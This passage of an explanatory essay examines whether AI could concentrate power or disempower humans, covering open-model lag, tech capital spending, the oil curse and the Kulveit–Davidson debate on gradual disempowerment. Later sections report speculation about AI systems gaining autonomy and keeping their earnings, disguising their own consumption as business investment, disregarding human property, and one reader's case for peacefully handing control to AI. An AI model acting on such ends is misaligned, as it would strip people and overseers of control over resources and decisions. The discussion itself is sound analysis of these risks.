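Another worry is that the most popular model would collect the most data from its users, improve faster and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib think this advantage mattered more when models learned mainly from text that people had written. Models now improve largely through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies therefore compete to build good practice problems. Relying too heavily on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became too flattering.

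The best check on these claims is how far other models lag behind the leaders. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without involving its maker. Using a broad index of tests, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. The delay depends on the task. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer delay for cybersecurity, while Mozilla estimated a delay of about four months in the length of task that models can complete.

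A firm that can charge monopoly prices for only a few months has little time to recover its costs. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reported in August that open models could now do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. It also described a growing fear in the industry that models would become interchangeable, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' profits.

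However, Raschka compares only released models, and he notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company could also keep its best model for its own use and compete with its former customers. A delay of a few months between closed and open models also matters more when progress is faster. On Mozilla's figures, the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every five and a half months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones can. If that length doubled every two months, the same delay would let closed models handle tasks more than four times as long.

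### Who owns the computers?

The money going into data centres suggests a much less open industry. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, including $220 billion by Amazon. This total is nearly three times what they spent two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). It could reach $828 billion with a fifth company included, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

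Both pictures can be accurate, because training a model that is slightly behind the best costs far less than running models for hundreds of millions of people. A new firm can rent computers from these companies instead of building its own data centres, but it then depends on them. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over its customers' models. Open weights don't remove this dependence. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), so it needs far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Amazon gives the model away and also rents out the kind of machines that can run it.

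*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) describes the markets for specialised chips, cloud computing and access to the most advanced models as closer to concentrated oligopoly than to perfect competition. Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their argument, but agree that those markets look more concentrated than the market for models. They think this could change, since Google, AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. They also consider a little market power useful, because the prospect of large profits encourages firms to fund research, as a patent does. For now, they would prefer that governments not intervene.

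To show what competition might lead to, they imagine a world economy that grows by 10% a year, from about $110 trillion today to $672 trillion in 2045. Four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of world output, but competition keeps their profit margins at 1%, like those of American grocery shops. Each company therefore earns $100 billion a year. Only the most successful technology firms earn that much today, but it would be a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profits are now. Investors in AI get a poor return, everyone else benefits from cheap AI, and inequality of wealth falls.

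Goldstein and Salib present this as one possibility among many, and they admit that a chipmaker with a monopoly could take the gains instead. The scenario has a bigger gap, which is that it doesn't explain who gets the other 94% of output. Cheap AI lowers prices for consumers, but it also makes replacing workers more profitable. Suppose a haulage company replaces its drivers with AI that costs almost nothing. Most of the saving goes to customers if haulage is competitive and to the company's owners if it isn't, but the drivers don't get their wages back either way. Trammell and Patel's spiral requires only that income goes mostly to capital of some kind and that few people own much of it, so it could happen without an AI monopoly. Competition between AI companies could therefore prevent a handful of technology fortunes without doing much for people who own nothing.

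### Who gets paid for information?

AI companies might also gain power by controlling information, even if their models were easy to copy. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, start from the old problem that information can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Societies have dealt with this through copyright, patents, secrecy and public funding. It has also helped that complicated information is hard to use, so people will pay an expert to interpret it.

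AI removes much of that last difficulty. Suppose a newspaper spends $50,000 on investigating a company. Once it publishes the story, an AI system can summarise the findings for people who never visit the paper's website, and an investment fund's system can trade on them within seconds. The newspaper gets little in return, while the fund profits in proportion to how much money it has to invest. Vincent and his co-authors conclude that when everybody can analyse public information, the people with the most capital benefit most from it. This gives newspapers, researchers and artists a reason to produce less or to keep their work secret.

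At the extreme, they foresee a "capital singularity", in which money, information and market power become concentrated in very few organisations, or only one, because every merger creates a firm stronger than its parts were separately. They offer no model or data showing that this would happen, and they acknowledge that the evidence on whether larger pools of capital earn higher returns has been mixed. The AI industry's history so far doesn't support the prediction either. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google had the money, the computers and the key invention in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it.

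Paying for information is a problem even without a singularity, and Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining to deal with it. Journalists, scientists, artists and online communities would pool the rights to their material in joint ventures. These ventures would negotiate with AI companies over payment and how the material could be used, and would try to stop the companies from training on copies they hadn't paid for. Competitors who agree on prices risk breaking competition law, so governments would need to create a legal exemption. Researchers would also have to find better ways of measuring how much a dataset contributes to a model. Vincent and colleagues don't expect open models to solve the problem, because the best closed models may stay ahead and making money from an open model still takes capital.

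Such bargaining would work best for information that AI companies can't get elsewhere. While a model can practise mathematics without anyone's permission, it can't learn yesterday's news or the contents of a hospital's unpublished records by practising. But if nine news agencies demand payment and a tenth doesn't, the companies can use the tenth. Developers in other countries might also ignore the arrangement, and it is difficult to remove what models have already learned.

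The money would also go to people whose knowledge AI companies still needed. Vincent and his co-authors want the coalition to include as many kinds of worker as possible, and a warehouse worker could in principle charge for recordings of how she does her job. But she could probably sell them only until robots had learned to do the job.

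## Would governments still serve people whose work they no longer need?

People who can't sell their work could still live on public benefits, and a country whose machines produced nearly everything could easily afford those benefits. Whether its government would keep paying them depends partly on why governments look after their citizens.

One explanation for why governments serve their people is that they need them. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend the vote. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states relied on their people for taxes, labour and military service, and that this did much to make states more responsive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) draw on his argument to warn that AI could end this reliance. Because states have always needed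 their people, people may not notice how much this protects them.

History partly supports this argument. Rulers in early modern England and France who tried to raise taxes met demands for representation, as Ross recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). But he also cites John Waterbury, who saw little sign of this in the Middle East, where heavy taxes led to revolts but not democracy. Slave owners also needed labour, but they took it by force. Being needed protects people only if they can withhold something the government can't easily get elsewhere.

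### What people can withhold

Most governments depend on money from people who work. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper about taxing the use of AI, describes taxes on labour as the largest source of government revenue. Collecting these taxes takes a good deal of voluntary cooperation, because no state can audit everybody. If machines did most of the work, the money would have to come from the firms that owned or used them.

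Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing work:

highest labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how much people cut back on taxed work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of GDP when capital's share is 40%, 33% when it is 60%, and less than 10% when it is 90%. Real governments would stay well below these ceilings, since reaching the 33% ceiling would mean taking about five-sixths of all pay in tax. But workers would remain important taxpayers in Albrecht's middle scenario, where capital's share is 60%. Governments would stop needing their money only if labour's share fell much further.

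The bargaining power workers had as taxpayers would then pass to businesses. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies would have to keep those companies content, or at least in the country. If competition held AI companies' profits close to zero, as Goldstein and Salib imagine, the government would depend instead on taxes from the businesses that had replaced their staff with AI.

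Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government can't do too much harm to the groups it recruits from, because its own forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. A single unit may also refuse to fire on a crowd. Refusal is never certain, and the authorities found men willing to break up the Manchester demonstration in 1819. But a ruler who thinks the troops might refuse may decide not to give the order.

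AI could take over much of this work through autonomous weapons and through surveillance that identifies the organisers of a protest before it starts. People would still have to build, maintain and direct the machines, and they could refuse, but there would be far fewer of them. A government that relies on 100,000 soldiers has to keep their households reasonably loyal, and those households have relatives all over the country. If it relied on 500 technicians, it could secure their loyalty by paying them very well.

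Civil servants and judges can restrain a government in smaller ways. A clerk can delay an order she thinks is illegal, leak it to a newspaper or make an exception for a family that the rule would ruin. She can also take bribes or treat people unfairly, which is one reason to automate her job. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI administration to be faster, more consistent and less corrupt, and to appeal to rulers because software doesn't form a rival centre of power. Most citizens might be pleased with the service. But a harmful order would take effect everywhere at once, with no official to object. People would still have a formal right of appeal, but it would be less useful if AI systems wrote laws too complicated to understand without another AI system.

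Finally, workers can put pressure on employers and governments by striking, but a strike would fail if AI could take over the work immediately. Consumers could still boycott a company, but people with little income have little spending to withdraw. The power to strike might grow before it disappeared, as pay does for the last holders of an essential skill in Restrepo's model. For example, the last people able to repair power stations could bring a country to a halt, but they might lose that power within a year.

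### Oil and the "intelligence curse"

Some governments already get much of their money without needing most people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, meaning income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field. Only a few people help produce this income, and the rest are mainly involved in spending it. Oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several neighbouring countries. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) sums up the suspected result as "no taxation, no representation."

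*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI brought in the money instead, spending on people would no longer pay for itself. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, for instance, but the state would get no financial return from funding the school.

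Drago and Laine expect this curse to be worse than the one they attribute to oil. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to run ministries and patrol the streets, whereas AI could eventually do those jobs. Oil also runs out, which gives countries such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries and train workers for them. AI would keep improving, so a government that relied on it for revenue would have less reason to prepare for a future without it.

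According to The Intelligence Curse, a warning sign that the curse is taking hold will be other countries' budgets looking more like those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30% of government revenue, and Saudi Arabia, where it supplies 75%. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world, so this sign could easily give a false alarm.

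Even autocrats with similar amounts of oil money treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had a little over $8,000 of resource income per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, public services grew quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. (Irwin and colleagues write that most people in rentier states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.)

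Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that rulers share oil wealth when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine accept that explanation but don't find it reassuring. A ruler with AI surveillance and armed drones might have little to fear from a revolt, and could withdraw benefits that an earlier ruler had granted out of fear.

### Does oil money keep autocrats in power?

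Ross (2001) was among the first to test the link between oil and autocracy statistically. He used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those that depended more on oil, gas and coal exports were less democratic five years later. He allowed for income, the size of the Muslim population, OECD membership and how democratic the country already was. Fuel exports worth about 45% of GDP, as in Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, were associated with a score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy. Exports of food and other crops showed no such effect, which fits the theory because farming employs many people and brings governments less revenue.

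His tests of why this happens are less conclusive. Countries that relied more on personal and company taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7%, and for military spending by 6%, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The tax measure also combines taxes on people with taxes on company profits, so it can't show what would happen if AI led governments to replace the first with the second.

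Countries with oil may also differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Ross reports in a footnote that when he accounted for all fixed differences between countries, by looking only at changes within each country over time, the effect was no longer distinguishable from chance.

Haber and Menaldo (2007) made this objection central to *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They thought Colombia was a better guide than Denmark to how Venezuela would have developed without oil. Colombia had been part of the same country until 1830 and was also poor and authoritarian when Venezuela discovered oil in 1917. They collected data from before countries became major producers to see what changed afterwards. In the 2011 version, which covered 1800 to 2006, they found no evidence that oil and other resources made countries less democratic. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources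 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data as Haber and Menaldo and reached a different conclusion. They point out that until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over their oil industries and began to collect the profits. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as those with it. Haber and Menaldo had combined about 175 years in which governments seldom received the profits with about 30 in which they did.

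Andersen and Ross also object to the count of 53 countries because it leaves out countries without oil. Many oil producers did become somewhat more democratic, but countries without oil made much more progress over the same period.

Later work mostly supports some link. Lall (2017) found that correcting for missing data favoured Andersen and Ross over Haber and Menaldo. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative effect that varied by region and type of institution. But Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that researchers have mistaken a particular series of events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. The timing could also have other explanations, since the Cold War ended about a decade after the oil industry changed hands.

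If oil money keeps autocrats in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with the general trend among these countries. There had been no such rise before the peak. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections became more competitive, although the countries remained much less democratic than those without oil.

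This is some of the best evidence that the source of a government's money matters, but it doesn't show that rulers gave people more say because they needed people's taxes. Rulers may have done so because they had less money to buy support and pay soldiers. A state funded by AI wouldn't have that shortage, so it may not matter much for AI which explanation is right.

Oil seems to have helped autocrats stay in power only after their governments, rather than foreign companies, got the profits. Most of the profits from AI now go to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s. Taxing those companies heavily could pay for generous benefits, but it would also give governments a large income that didn't depend on most people's work.

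### Why Norway stayed democratic

Ross (2015) reviews the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and concludes that oil helps existing autocracies last. No autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. He finds the evidence on existing democracies much less clear. Some studies suggest that oil makes them more stable, others find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies with strong institutions but weakens the rest.

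Norway is the usual example of a democracy that handled oil well. It has saved much of the money in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905. When it discovered oil, it already had a capable civil service with little corruption, reliable courts and newspapers that examined what the government did. These institutions would have made it harder for a politician to use the oil money to stay in office.

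The same pattern seems to hold more widely. According to Drago and Laine's summary of a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

This doesn't prove that institutions made the difference. One LessWrong reader of Drago and Laine's essays, *The Intelligence Curse*, objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways to show that. Wealth is one of them. In Ross's 2001 model, a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points on the ten-point scale if its income had been $800 per person, but only 0.16 points if its income had been $8,000. Countries with strong institutions are usually rich as well, so it is hard to tell whether institutions or wealth protected them.

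Norway is also an incomplete test of what AI might do. About 70% of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, including taxes on work, and people still staff its army, courts and ministries. Its experience shows that a good democracy can survive a very large windfall, but nobody knows whether one could survive if its government hardly needed people at all.

### Votes, courts and generosity

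A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Politicians who ignored a jobless majority would lose the next election, and a court can enforce a right to benefits even if the claimant pays no tax. Drago and Laine agree that people matter to governments partly because they vote, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the intelligence curse. Their argument is therefore much weaker for a working democracy than for an autocracy.

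Retired people are good evidence that governments would still serve people whose work they no longer need. Most of them pay little tax on work, can't strike and will never serve in an army, yet politicians in many countries are afraid to cut their pensions. Voting rights also outlasted the need for mass armies, which had helped to create them. Britain ended conscription in the 1960s and the United States in the 1970s, and neither country took away anybody's vote as a result.

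Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these protections arose and have so far survived while governments still needed people in other ways. Pensioners have working children, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so a politician who cut pensions would anger people whose labour the country needed. When conscription ended, governments still needed workers and taxpayers. No country has yet tried to keep its elections and courts going without needing its people as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

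Elections and courts also depend on some of the people whom AI might replace. A defeated president leaves office partly because soldiers, police officers and civil servants would refuse to obey one who stayed. Courts rely on officials to carry out their rulings. If machines did these jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a leader could ignore an election or a judgment with much less help, although that would be a deliberate seizure of power and not an effect of ordinary markets.

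The order in which AI replaces people could therefore matter a great deal. If it replaced office and factory workers long before soldiers and civil servants, citizens would lose their economic leverage while they could still vote, sue and count on officials to respect the result. They could use that time to secure their incomes and keep people in charge of the police and the courts. If governments automated their armed forces and administration first, perhaps because they feared falling behind a rival state, people might still have jobs but find it much harder to resist a government that ignored them.

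Governments might also support people out of generosity. If a very small tax could support everybody, as Mowshowitz expects, a ruler who cared even slightly about the population might think it worthwhile. Drago and Laine answer that countries compete, so one that taxed AI to pay everybody an income could fall behind one that didn't. That is a serious worry if the tax is large, but a small tax would slow a country's growth only a little.

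A government's generosity protects people better from poverty than from loss of influence. Oman's children were far more likely to survive in 2010 than in 1971, but the sultan still ruled. People who depend on benefits they can't defend may live comfortably for generations or lose everything when a less generous ruler takes over.

### Who would lose influence?

The argument from dependence applies to most people but not all. In Equatorial Guinea, the majority had almost no say over the oil money, but the president and his circle had a great deal. AI could make such a group smaller. Oil-rich rulers have to share their wealth with generals and other powerful supporters to keep them loyal, and a ruler with automated forces might need fewer of them. Those who remained in charge would have more control over their country than any king or dictator has had, because they would not need anyone who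 could refuse to cooperate.

A government's independence from its citizens therefore can't explain how the rulers themselves might lose influence. Kulveit and colleagues think rulers could lose it too, but their case depends on a further argument that the economy, culture and the state could push one another away from what any human wants.

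## Could all humans lose influence even if every AI does as it is told?

Kulveit and colleagues think even rulers could lose influence without anyone seizing power or any AI disobeying. In their account, companies, governments and ordinary users each hand decisions to AI for sensible reasons, and together these choices leave nobody in control of society.

Their argument makes six claims, in this order:

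1. Large institutions such as markets and governments mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them that way: people's deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and the institutions' need for human work and thought.
3. If institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
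5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a problem in one can make the others worse.
6. If all three drift far enough, especially together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Obedient AI could make the problem in the fourth claim worse. Suppose a games company earns more when players can't stop playing. An AI system told to increase playing time would be doing its job if it found better ways to keep them hooked.

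### How people steer institutions

People influence society deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott companies, give to charity or refuse to work in industries they dislike. They also influence it without intending to, through everyday work and spending. Someone who buys a coffee depends on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, most of whom work for money to spend on things they want themselves. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, so firms mostly do well by supplying what people will pay for.

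Kulveit and colleagues think this unplanned influence is the more important of the two. If AI did most of the work, most people would have less to spend, and firms would earn more of their money from other firms and governments. AI systems might also make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers. A company that insisted on human approval for each decision would probably lose business to faster rivals.

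People might lose abilities as well as income. A student who expects AI to do a job within ten years has less reason to train for it, and an employer has less reason to train anyone to do it. The shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to use AI.

### Cultures that no longer need followers

The most original part of the argument is about culture, which here includes beliefs, habits, stories and art. Kulveit and colleagues treat these as competing to spread, some by helping people and others by exploiting their weaknesses. A good recipe spreads because people who use it eat well, while a conspiracy theory may spread because it is exciting, even if it harms those who believe it.

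Until now, there has been a limit to how much a culture could harm its own members, because it depended on them to survive. A movement that told its followers to stop growing food would soon have no followers, and one that merely weakened them would tend to lose out to healthier groups. This protection has never been reliable, and plenty of destructive ideologies have lasted long enough to kill enormous numbers of people. But AI could remove the limit altogether. If AI systems could write an ideology's books, spread its message and do its work, the ideology could keep growing even while it ruined its human followers.

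AI could also speed up cultural change. People have slowly learned to recognise spam and some kinds of online propaganda, but they would have less time to learn if AI could test thousands of new versions a day.

A cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. Kulveit and colleagues' early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training material for later models. Even models from other companies could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. But Sydney became famous because people found it fascinating, so the example doesn't show that culture can continue without them.

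In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts that culture would lose an important limit, but he thinks people would still keep it in check as customers. AI might produce most films and articles, but people with money would decide which ones succeeded. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were doing well.

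Jan Kulveit, the paper's joint lead author, replied that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. For example, he said that anonymous accounts run by people with little money in India and Pakistan influence right-wing debate in the United States and even Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced culture and so could control them. That is true, but an owner may care only about the income, just as plenty of people already publish clickbait that they would not want their own children to read.

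Another participant in the discussion compared this with the French court, which read Voltaire although he attacked its privileges, because no defender of the aristocracy was as witty. AI could make such talent cheap. Even if defenders of human control paid for only 1% of AI-written content, it might be as entertaining as the other 99%, and readers could choose the side they preferred. This seems a good reason to doubt that people would be argued out of power simply because they were outnumbered, though it is a weaker reason if readers prefer flattery.

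### How the losses could feed one another

People usually expect the state to restrain companies, and public opinion to restrain the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the same connections can carry harm. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. An industry that profited from replacing people with AI could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising, win weaker rules and use the extra profit to do more of both. (Giving the state the job of protecting people's incomes may also just move the problem to the state.)

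Davidson asks why the three areas, which start out healthy, wouldn't keep one another that way. People with money could fund campaigns, for example, and voters could protect their incomes. David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, appears to have written the reply. He agrees that the economy and culture are closely linked, but sees no reason they couldn't go wrong together. He is particularly worried that people will come to believe it is good to hand AI as much power as possible, as quickly as possible.

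Feedback can amplify a gain in human influence as well as a loss, so the argument depends on what starts the change. The most likely trigger is a large fall in what people earn from work. That would initially reduce most people's influence, but owners of capital would be getting richer at the time.

Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but have less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure basic needs or freedoms.

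| Area | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or benefits, but most activity serves AI operations | People can't afford enough land, energy or food |
| Culture | Human art flourishes but has little effect on the wider culture | People can't understand the culture around them, or it manipulates them |
| State | People vote and get good services, but their votes change little | The state treats people as a nuisance and restricts their basic freedoms |

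They compare relative loss of influence to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped their artists produce elaborate work and reach wide audiences, yet their cultures have little influence on the countries around them. Such a loss could be hard to notice while living standards were rising. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep their formal authority after losing their real influence.

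People can delegate decisions without losing influence, though, as they already do with pilots and surgeons. Davidson thinks it could be a serious mistake *not* to hand decisions to AI that was more competent than people and served them well. In the LessWrong discussion of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader went further, arguing that a peaceful transfer of power to AI need not be bad if people came to see sophisticated AI systems as deserving control of the future, just as their children do. Another asked whether this was just "complete, advance capitulation to whoever takes over". Davidson's position is easier to accept, because people who delegate can still object to the result, and the danger begins when their objections no longer change anything.

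### From most people to everyone

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either require AI that doesn't serve human interests or end with a few people holding power. He accepts that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer needed, and that markets might enrich a small elite without anyone plotting it. But he can't see how the elite would then lose power too.

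He imagines the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies, perhaps a few dozen people. Their AI systems, if truthful, would warn them that they were about to lose control. A group this small should be able to reach an agreement, particularly as its members would deal with one another repeatedly and could punish anyone who cheated. AI could help them negotiate, and none of them would want to end up powerless.

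Kulveit rejects the assumption that a few dozen people control a state or a large company. The person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than they control it. A chief executive who stopped pursuing profit, for example, would soon lose the job. Kulveit therefore expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution rather than its leaders. If the American government's AI served the government as a whole, officials might approve whatever it recommended. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, which he expects both officials and citizens to resist.

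Whether Kulveit's argument holds depends on what "alignment" means. He says it holds even for AI that "does what the developer wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. It would not hold for AI that fulfilled humanity's considered wishes, which is a much higher standard than obedience. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that making individual AI systems serve people well isn't enough unless the institutions using them do too.

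*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes how AI that obeys the company using it could still have bad results for everyone. AI gets better at whatever firms can measure, while the people who check its work become fewer and more overstretched. Markets then drift towards a "Hollow Economy", in which measured output rises sharply but people get less and less real benefit from it. For instance, a training company might sell millions of courses that raise test scores without teaching customers much. In the paper's model, shared ways of verifying results, proper liability for harm, and AI designed to fail safely when human checks lapse could prevent this drift.

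In response to Kulveit's reply, Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't see what was happening and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Officials might be unable to change the goals on their own, because designers who want the AI to refuse a president's unlawful orders, as a safeguard against a coup, have to deny any single person full control of it. People could still change its instructions through the legislature, as long as legislators understood what they were voting on and had the power to enforce it.

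Krueger replies that, whether or not AI serves institutions, leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power after which their AI does as it pleases with what they own. If some people took that deal, others might have to take it too, because anyone who fell behind now would have no power left to protect later. Even if all the leaders wanted to stop, they might disagree about how to divide the benefits of cooperating.

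Davidson objected that the leader in this story must have an AI that doesn't represent their interests, since otherwise they could hand over to one that did. Krueger disagreed, because the leader has chosen the bargain. He added that his main worry was instead that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, so competition would stop people from using it even if they knew how to make it. That may well be the more realistic danger, but it isn't a case in which every AI does as it is told.

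### Would owners keep what they own?

Davidson objects on economic grounds that if people stopped earning wages, the income would go to the owners of capital, who would be human. AI systems don't own property or draw a salary. Competition wouldn't require owners to change this, because an owner can let an AI run a business unsupervised and still collect the profits.

He also considers what would happen if AI systems did earn wages. Because AI systems are easy to copy, competition would push their pay down towards the cost of the computing power they run on. They would have nothing left to save, and people would have nearly all the spare money in the economy. If some AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax them. One critic replied that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow, although some do earn more than their costs and gain lasting advantages. An AI might also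 disguise its own consumption as investment, for example by buying computers that the business didn't need. Davidson thought this was an interesting way for an economy to shift towards what AI systems prefer.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humans could lose influence even if they owned everything at the start. At the beginning of the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of Europe's capital and controlled its politics. Within one or two centuries they had lost their dominance, in many countries without a violent revolution. Millidge gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories and railways, and landowners couldn't easily buy a share of every promising new firm. They also couldn't tell how much a site was worth to a manufacturer, so they charged too little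 rent to capture all the gains. Those who did invest in new companies had much less say in them than the managers.

Even small losses of ownership would eventually add up. Suppose people own everything at first and lose 1% of their remaining share to independent AI systems in each round of growth. They would own about half of the economy after 69 rounds and about a tenth after 229. Millidge thinks established owners in today's economy probably keep less than half of the value from new growth. If people kept half of their share in each round, they would own less than 1% of the economy after seven rounds. They might still be much richer than before, because the whole economy would have grown.

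That result assumes that people never regain any of what they lose. If they still lost 1% of their share in each round but recovered 4% of what the AI systems owned, through taxes or trade, their share would settle at 80%. The outcome therefore depends on how the rate of loss compares with the rate of recovery, and the rate of recovery depends largely on politics.

The history is also disputed. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, about 2% of the population, and that today's titled British families are a tiny remnant of that class. A reader also asked for figures on what typically happened to aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution. Those figures would be a much better test than a few famous families.

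A more serious objection is that the aristocrats lost ground to people who wanted money and power for themselves, whereas obedient AI would have no such ambitions. One reader argued that the right comparison is an industrial revolution in which aristocrats with a given percentage of the capital also had that percentage of all industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. It is hard to see why those aristocrats would have declined. Millidge himself assumes AI systems that act independently and keep what they earn, and he thinks there is little direct economic reason to build them when controllable ones are available. Such systems might still arise by mistake, through hostile people or because firms kept granting AI a little more autonomy. His arguments about leakage therefore apply mainly after AI has stopped working only for people.

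Millidge's point about managers is relevant even if AI is obedient. Someone might own 1% of a company run by AI and understand nothing about what the company does. If the AI served the company, that shareholder would have to trust that dividends would keep coming. Kulveit draws a comparison with Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from bodies that collected money for medieval kings to spend. It still collects in the king's name, but he now has very little say in how much it takes or where the money goes.

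Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later British monarchs gave way peacefully after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France. On this reading, the history resembles a violent AI takeover in some countries, followed by surrender in others. The example shows that a legal claim to power can outlast the ability to use it, but not that power can gradually disappear without a fight.

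Owners also rely on the state to enforce their property rights. Davidson asked why this would matter more in future, since property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answering for Kulveit replied that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader doubted that very powerful AI would respect human property if it disliked the results, though such an AI would no longer be obedient. The same reader also expected most people to find the distribution of ownership grossly unfair and try to change it, which could happen however obedient the AI was. Such a change would shift power from some humans to others.

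The person answering for Kulveit also noted that, even with excellent AI advice, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Others replied that this rule would restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the rule would favour the few people with access.

### Davidson's own best case

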